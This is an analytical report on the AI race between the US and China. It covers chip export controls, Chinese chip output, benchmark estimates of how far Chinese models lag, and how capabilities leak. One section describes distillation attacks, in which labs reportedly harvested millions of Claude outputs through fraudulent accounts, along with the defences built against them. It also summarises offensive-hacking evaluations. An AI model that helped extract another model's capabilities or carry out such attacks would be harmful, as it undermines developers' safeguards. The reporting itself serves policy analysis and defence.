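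Machines already in China also need spare parts and maintenance. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to their products. A later compromise would let ASML service restricted machines with American permission. Before that change, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable between partners. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the measure could be delayed until the next year.

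### How far China has got

| Technology | Leader's volume production | China's first working copy | China's volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre processors | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, 2021 | Phone chips, 2023 |
| AI chips near the H100's level | Nvidia, 2022 | Huawei, about 2024, at 60–70% of its speed | From 2025, partly with processors made by TSMC |
| HBM3 memory | SK Hynix, 2022 | CXMT, samples reported in 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
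| EUV machines | ASML, chips on sale in 2019 | None yet; a prototype has produced EUV light | Target of 2028 for first working chips, perhaps 2030 |

SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, reported finding a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale since 2021. SMIC had made the chip with DUV machines and repeated exposures. In August 2023 Huawei put a more complex 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a phone, five years after TSMC began volume production of 7-nanometre chips. By October 2026 Huawei had shipped over 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

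Success with phone chips says less about AI chips than it seems to, because an AI processor is much larger. In the simplest model of yield, defects fall at random on the wafer, and the share of chips that escape them is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI processors had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. For a processor of 6.65 square centimetres, a 40 percent yield implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. On the same production line, a phone chip of 1.1 square centimetres would have a yield of about 86 percent. So SMIC could have a perfectly good business in phone chips while throwing away most of its AI chips.

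SMIC has kept improving without EUV. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone chip made with SMIC's newer N+3 process, which packs circuits more densely but still falls well short of foreign rivals in energy efficiency. Lee puts N+3 in the 7-nanometre class, whereas TSMC was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips in 2020.

Huawei's AI chip output is harder to date because many of the chips contain processors that TSMC made. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors for Huawei through intermediaries before discovering the arrangement. The Ascend 910C combines two of them, so this stock alone could have supplied up to a million chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips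 that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026.

Huawei has since moved the launch of the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company also presented an architecture for linking a million processors, which is a way to compensate for weak chips by using more of them, and admitted that it could not meet demand. The earlier launch date is evidence about Huawei's chip design, but it is little evidence of how many chips SMIC can make.

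Memory may now be the tighter limit. Until December 2024 Chinese companies could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung, and they stockpiled it. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, reportedly sent customers samples of HBM3 in 2025 and aimed for volume production in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for only about 250,000 chips.

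Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, so it does not yet count as a first working copy. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001 and did not reach commercial chips until 2019. The Chinese team has a finished design to follow and, according to Reuters, parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, but it still lacks a supplier of mirrors as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

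### How many Chinese chips replace 100,000 from Nvidia?

Suppose Chinese companies have to replace N Nvidia chips with the Ascend 910C. If one 910C does a fraction r of the work of an Nvidia chip, they need N/r of them. Each contains two processors, a share y of the processors work, and d of them fit on a wafer. The number of wafers is therefore

wafers = 2N / (r × y × d)

*China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives two values for r. The 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of an H100, and has about a seventh of the throughput of the B300, a Blackwell chip, in four-bit arithmetic. The table uses an r of 65 percent for the H100 and 80 processors per wafer, and excludes packaging losses.

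| Replacing 100,000 | Ascend 910C chips | HBM stacks | Wafers at 40% yield | Wafers at 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 154,000 | 1.2 million | 9,600 | 6,400 |
| B300 (2025) | 700,000 | 5.6 million | 43,800 | 29,200 |

The 600,000 chips planned for 2026 would replace about 86,000 B300s. Raising the yield from 40 to 60 percent would save a third of the wafers but no memory, and replacing 100,000 B300s would take nearly three times the HBM that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT in a year. These estimates depend heavily on the ratio of seven chips to one B300, which is based on four-bit arithmetic. That arithmetic is mostly used for running models and suits the B300 particularly well, so the ratio for training would probably be lower. But 700,000 chips need far more electricity and wiring than 100,000 B300s, and a large training run would lose more time to communication between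 them.

### Compute, smuggling and shortage

Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China had 15 percent. Those clusters held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide theirs, so China's true share could well differ. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that the chips Huawei makes each year would provide 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He used Huawei's roadmap at the time, and the earlier-than-planned launch of the Ascend 960 should raise the 2027 figure.

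Smuggling and rental add to what China makes itself. The figures below are rough, and some of them overlap.

| Channel | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Smuggled into China in 2024 (Center for a New American Security) | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 |
| Sold to Chinese companies abroad, May 2025 to May 2026 (an industry source) | Hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Nvidia's deals with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China | $12 billion |
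| Nvidia revenue at risk next year from the rule of November 2026 (Jefferies, an investment bank) | $44 billion to $62 billion |

The estimate of sales abroad comes from The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), the Megaspeed figure from Johnson, and the Jefferies forecast from Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If the 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s, Huawei would have needed about 215,000 of its 910C chips to match them, more than Kessler thought it could make in all of 2025. Based on the Jefferies forecast, Chinese demand through foreign data centres may have been several times larger than Nvidia's legal sales to China, which were running at under $10 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. But some of the revenue at risk comes from other customers in the five countries that now need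 licences.

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its supply to serve existing customers. Both had an interest in blaming the shortage, since it excuses any lag. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model is better evidence because it attributes a specific weakness, narrower knowledge of the world than the leading American models have, to less compute in training.

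Some of the most recent evidence suggests instead that the controls are leaking. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell systems, possibly in data centres outside China. The article does not describe these signs, so its support for the claim is weak. If the claim is right, models released in 2026 are poor evidence of how China would do with only its own chips.

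### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls say less compute means fewer experiments, smaller training runs and fewer users served. Opponents say the bans shelter Chinese chipmakers from competition and cost American and Dutch companies sales. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues restrictions only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said for years that giving up the Chinese market harmed the United States.

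China's drive for self-reliance in chips began before the controls of 2022. The government created its national chip fund in 2014 and in 2015 set the targets that it missed in 2020. Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chip for data centres in 2019, and SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2021. Earlier American measures probably had an effect, since Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and had to look for a factory at home.

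Opponents of the controls have a better case on demand. While Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, few wanted Huawei's. Biren's revenue rose almost twentyfold in a year, to $184 million in the first half of 2026, and Hart expects Huawei to have about 60 percent of the Chinese market by the end of the year. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, says Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though the company admits market figures are hard to collect. But this surge came while Washington was offering the H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware. In 2026, Beijing therefore provided much of the protection for Chinese chipmakers, as Napoleon did for the spinners of northern France. American policy may still have hastened this.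 Beijing let its companies buy Nvidia's chips fairly freely until the supply became unreliable, and a ban that changes every few months gives Chinese buyers a reason to switch without denying them much compute.

Export controls have cost Nvidia less than the headline figures for lost sales. Colette Kress, an Nvidia executive, said that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's overall revenue. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, it can sell the chips withheld from China to other customers. ASML has more to lose, because fewer other customers want the older machines that China buys.

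The claim that controls slow Chinese AI is hard to test before about 2024. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which alarmed American investors in January 2025, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules and could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 therefore showed what good engineers could do under loose controls. The shortage should show more clearly in models trained after the old stocks had aged, and the V3.2 report is consistent with this. Smuggling and chip rental reduce the shortage, and renting chips abroad was mostly legal until November 2026.

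The controls on machines allow a clearer comparison. Chinese companies could buy DUV machines, and they reached 7 nanometres three years after TSMC, or five years after it in volume production. They have never been able to buy an EUV machine. If the Shenzhen project meets its target of 2028, or the more cautious date of 2030, China will get its first working chips from its own EUV machines nine to eleven years after ASML's customers got theirs. Part of the difference must come from the difficulty of EUV itself, which took ASML almost two decades to develop. Dassen may also be right that the refusal to sell made Beijing fund the project more generously, but the delay is still longest for the machines China could not buy.

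## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chinese AI chips are years behind American ones, but Chinese models are only months behind. Estimates made in 2026 put the models' lag at four to nine months, while other figures put the performance gap at a few percent. Most of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap.

### Epoch AI's index

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It reached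 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was never shorter than four.

A second comparison is between open-weight models, which anyone may download, and closed ones. It gives similar results to the first because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months and eight points behind the best closed one between January and May 2026.

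Those two numbers look inconsistent. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points should be worth

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Part of the difference comes from a lenient definition of catching up. Scores are uncertain, so the institute recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The frontier had also been moving faster than usual, gaining almost nine points in the five months to late April 2026, so eight points represented less time than they would at the long-run rate. But eight points is also roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months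 apart. Four, six, seven and eight months are therefore all defensible estimates of the same gap.

### The government's tests

The US Commerce Department has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from exam statistics. Each model i has an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

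p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which model solved which task, giving equal weight to five subjects. On CAISI's ability scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

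In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on some of those tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
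| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |

The mathematics and science tests hardly separate the models, because all of them score near the maximum. The gap is wider on hacking and on the two tests whose questions are not public. This pattern predates V4 Pro. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored within about three points of GPT-5 on the science questions but solved 40 percent of one set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 74 percent.

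The lag had shortened by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released in the previous two months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar improvement, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. It put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on tasks that require a long series of steps.

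### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and verdicts on the model varied widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites. The ranking came from Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. K3 tied with Sol on Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

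A week later the British and American evaluators published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking and gave no lag in months. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 of these into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 managed none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

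Epoch AI's index gave a result in between, scoring K3 at 157.3 and the leader, Fable 5, at 162.5. An American model had first beaten K3's score by more than a point in early March, so the lag was a little over four months. In the blog post *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess.

These results can all be right. Arena measures which answer people prefer after a quick look, so it rewards good-looking web pages. The hacking tests measure whether a model can finish a long job in which one wrong step may ruin the rest.

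### What a 2.7 percent gap means

Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2026 that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent that March. This figure comes from Arena ratings, where the difference was 39 points. As on CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the chance that a user prefers the American model's answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

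Users would choose the American answer over the Chinese one about 56 times in 100. That gap is small, but it measures only which answers users prefer.

The percentage means very little because Arena's formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model would change no prediction. A 39-point lead equals 2.7 percent only because the ratings are around 1,450. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points higher, the same lead would be 1.6 percent, and if it had started 1,000 points lower, almost 9 percent. Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary in the same way. By this arithmetic, GPT-4, from March 2023, was only 22 percent behind the best model of June 2026.

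Other percentages in the news need the same caution. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that put the gap at 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. A fall within one series is some evidence that Chinese models were gaining, but percentages from different scales cannot be compared.

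### The November releases

The measured lag also depends on the date chosen. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose score American models had passed seven months earlier. The next day, Kimi K3 cut the lag to just over four months. Measuring just after a Chinese release therefore gives a shorter lag, while waiting for an American release gives a longer one.

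In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Kimi K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in mid-August. If no Chinese model had passed it by the time Fable 5.2 came out, the lag would have grown to eight months and the gap from 5 points to nearly 17. Chinese companies have released newer models since, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so the actual lag and gap may be smaller.

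In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned on November 27 that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could reach nine months. Ahmed blames export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates". After the evaluation of V4 Pro, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* accepted that DeepSeek might have tuned its model to public benchmarks, but also offered a less charitable reading, in which American models do best on tests that only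 the American government can run. An evaluator can also tilt the results unintentionally by checking some models' set-ups less carefully than others. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

In CAISI's defence, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. Only one of the two non-public tests, PortBench, is the government's. The other belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, and V4 Pro was far behind on it too. CAISI also published results that favour China, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

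Better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government. Its index put V4 Pro at 149.2, within a point of GPT-5, the model CAISI had also matched it with. The eight-month estimate therefore does not seem to depend on the government's private test. The critics still have a point about PortBench, since outsiders cannot see the test to check it. Both evaluators are also American and share some benchmarks, so their agreement would not reveal a bias in those benchmarks.

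### What the measures miss

All these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. An American company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and Epoch AI says that closed labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians that is marked unreleased and has no score. The lag between what the laboratories actually have is

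true lag = measured lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If the measured lag is six months, and American companies wait four months to release a model while Chinese ones wait one, the true lag is nine months. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual delays. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of how much the measured lag can miss. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, scored 57 percent at building attacks on browser software, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, and 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

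For some users, however, the gap is smaller than the tests suggest. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, whereas customers get versions that refuse many hacking requests. Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because American models had declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

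Benchmark tuning makes models look better than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls a subtle form of it standard across the industry and says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. American companies do this too, so tuning shortens the measured lag only if Chinese companies do more of it, which they probably do. Z.ai is listed on the stock market, and its benchmark rankings directly affect its share price, according to Interconnects. Open-weight models also tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, as heavier tuning would lead us to expect. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, its K3 model beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Independent testers rated K3 less favorably, though Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked it third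 in the world.

Most indexes also leave out cost. A business may prefer a model that is six months behind if it is much cheaper. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model was more expensive than an American model of similar ability. By the spring of 2026, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test. But the price advantage seems to shrink near the frontier. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04.

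The benchmarks also lean towards coding, mathematics and science. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* covers office-work tests that the company designed itself. On professional spreadsheets, the top six models in autumn 2026 were all American, and the best solved only 38 percent of the tasks. On tax work, Kimi K3 scored 12 percent, level with one recent American model and ahead of another. On an Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46 percent of questions correctly, up from its predecessor's 33 percent, but its rate of made-up answers rose from 39 to 51 percent.

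### Shrinking, holding or growing?

The lag is shorter than it was in early 2024, when China still had no match for GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old. Since then it has mostly ranged between four and nine months, without a clear trend. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that the lag narrowed in the summer of 2026, but the November releases have probably reversed much of that. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has, if anything, grown slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

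Like the follower in the engine example, China has kept a steady lag in months while falling further behind in performance. Before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, and the same lag now means a gap of about eight points. thezvi likewise observes that "the months are denser now".

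These lags are very short compared with those in the industrial cases. Soviet mainframes arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied, and SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips came three years after TSMC's. Even Samsung, which caught up unusually fast in memory, was about a year behind on its fourth generation of chips. But a year was only part of a memory generation, which lasted three to five years. American companies set a new record on Epoch AI's index about every seven or eight weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, so a Chinese model seven months behind is about four record-setting models behind.

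## How model capabilities leak: papers, open weights, distillation and theft

Rival models get some of their capability from American laboratories. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies build with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from the United States, including smuggled chips, returning researchers and training on the outputs of American models. The larger the American-derived part, the more American policy could lengthen China's lag.

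These channels transfer different amounts of capability. A paper describes an idea, which the reader still has to turn into a model. Open weights provide a complete model, though rarely the best one. Distillation copies some of the capabilities of the best models on sale, and stealing those models' weights would transfer all of them.

### Papers and people

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, then the leading language model, in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced how nine similar models spread. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first openly released model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper.

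Copying GPT-3 was much cheaper than inventing it. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and Meta about $6 million for OPT-175B. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people to OpenAI's 25. But DeepMind and Meta were unusual among followers in having plenty of chips and experienced researchers. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for about a year, and Cottier thought such delays significantly slowed the spread of these models.

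Laboratories have since become more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method. When the company released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the reasoning itself from users. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and published its method. This replication was much faster than GPT-3's despite the secrecy, perhaps because skilled rivals can narrow their search once they know that a method works. American agencies say that DeepSeek also trained on American models' outputs, so R1 is imperfect evidence of how well secrecy works.

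Most of what the papers now omit is know-how about training, which is hard to contain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey some of it. They recommend giving each researcher only the parts needed for the job. Full protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel, remote work and communication, which would slow the laboratory's own research.

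Few experienced people seem to move to China permanently and take this know-how with them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

An employee can also take documents. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while he was involved with Chinese start-ups, including one he had founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took designs for the systems that train models, not a trained model, so anyone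 using them would still have needed the chips and engineers to rebuild the system, much like the Soviet computer makers who had IBM's documents. The verdict does not show that any Chinese model improved because of the theft.

### What open weights give a follower

When a company publishes a model's weights, others can run the model, retrain it for their own purposes and use its answers to train other models. They need chips and some engineering skill, but no experience of training a large model. A country with no frontier laboratory can therefore have a model only months behind the frontier for the cost of running it. It then depends on the next release, like the buyer of a turnkey factory who cannot design a new plant. That release may not come, because Chinese laboratories seem to be starting to keep their best models proprietary, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

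Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, American companies benefit too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on them. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. The terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way, so a Western laboratory can legally learn more from a Chinese model than from a rival American one.

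### How distillation works

In distillation, a weaker model, the student, learns to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, whose student learned to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives each possible next word w a probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w). Training adjusts the student to reduce

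loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where the sum runs over all possible words. If the teacher thinks "Paris" is 90 percent likely and "Lyon" 6 percent, the student learns both facts at once. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so the loss becomes −ln q(chosen word), and the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

The teacher model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

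### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to evade its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

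The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The last column of the table shows the company's totals divided by the length of each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
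| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models. Not every exchange in the table became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean data it had already collected.

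That same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory. They named six companies, called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

Parts of the advisory are careless. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after V3 and R1 came out. Later updates of the two models might explain this, but the advisory does not mention them. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report names only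 Z.ai as having targeted Fable and says that Z.ai gave up.

Chinese documents independently support the general charge. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. This does not confirm Anthropic's counts, which nobody outside the company can check.

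The three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai questioned Washington's motives, arguing that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, aligned with American interests. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that in September the Chinese government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

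### Defences

Anthropic blocks suspicious traffic, asks some users to prove their identity and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning.

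This evidence is early and comes from the company that built the defences, which can count only the extraction it detects. Martindale thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that conversations bought from third parties are much harder to control. The American agencies advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the stolen data less useful but could also give innocent customers worse answers.

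As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

### How much distillation transfers

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. The researchers trained copies of it on worked solutions from three commercial models and compared them with a copy trained only on questions and final answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each copy solved.

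| Training material | School word problems (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

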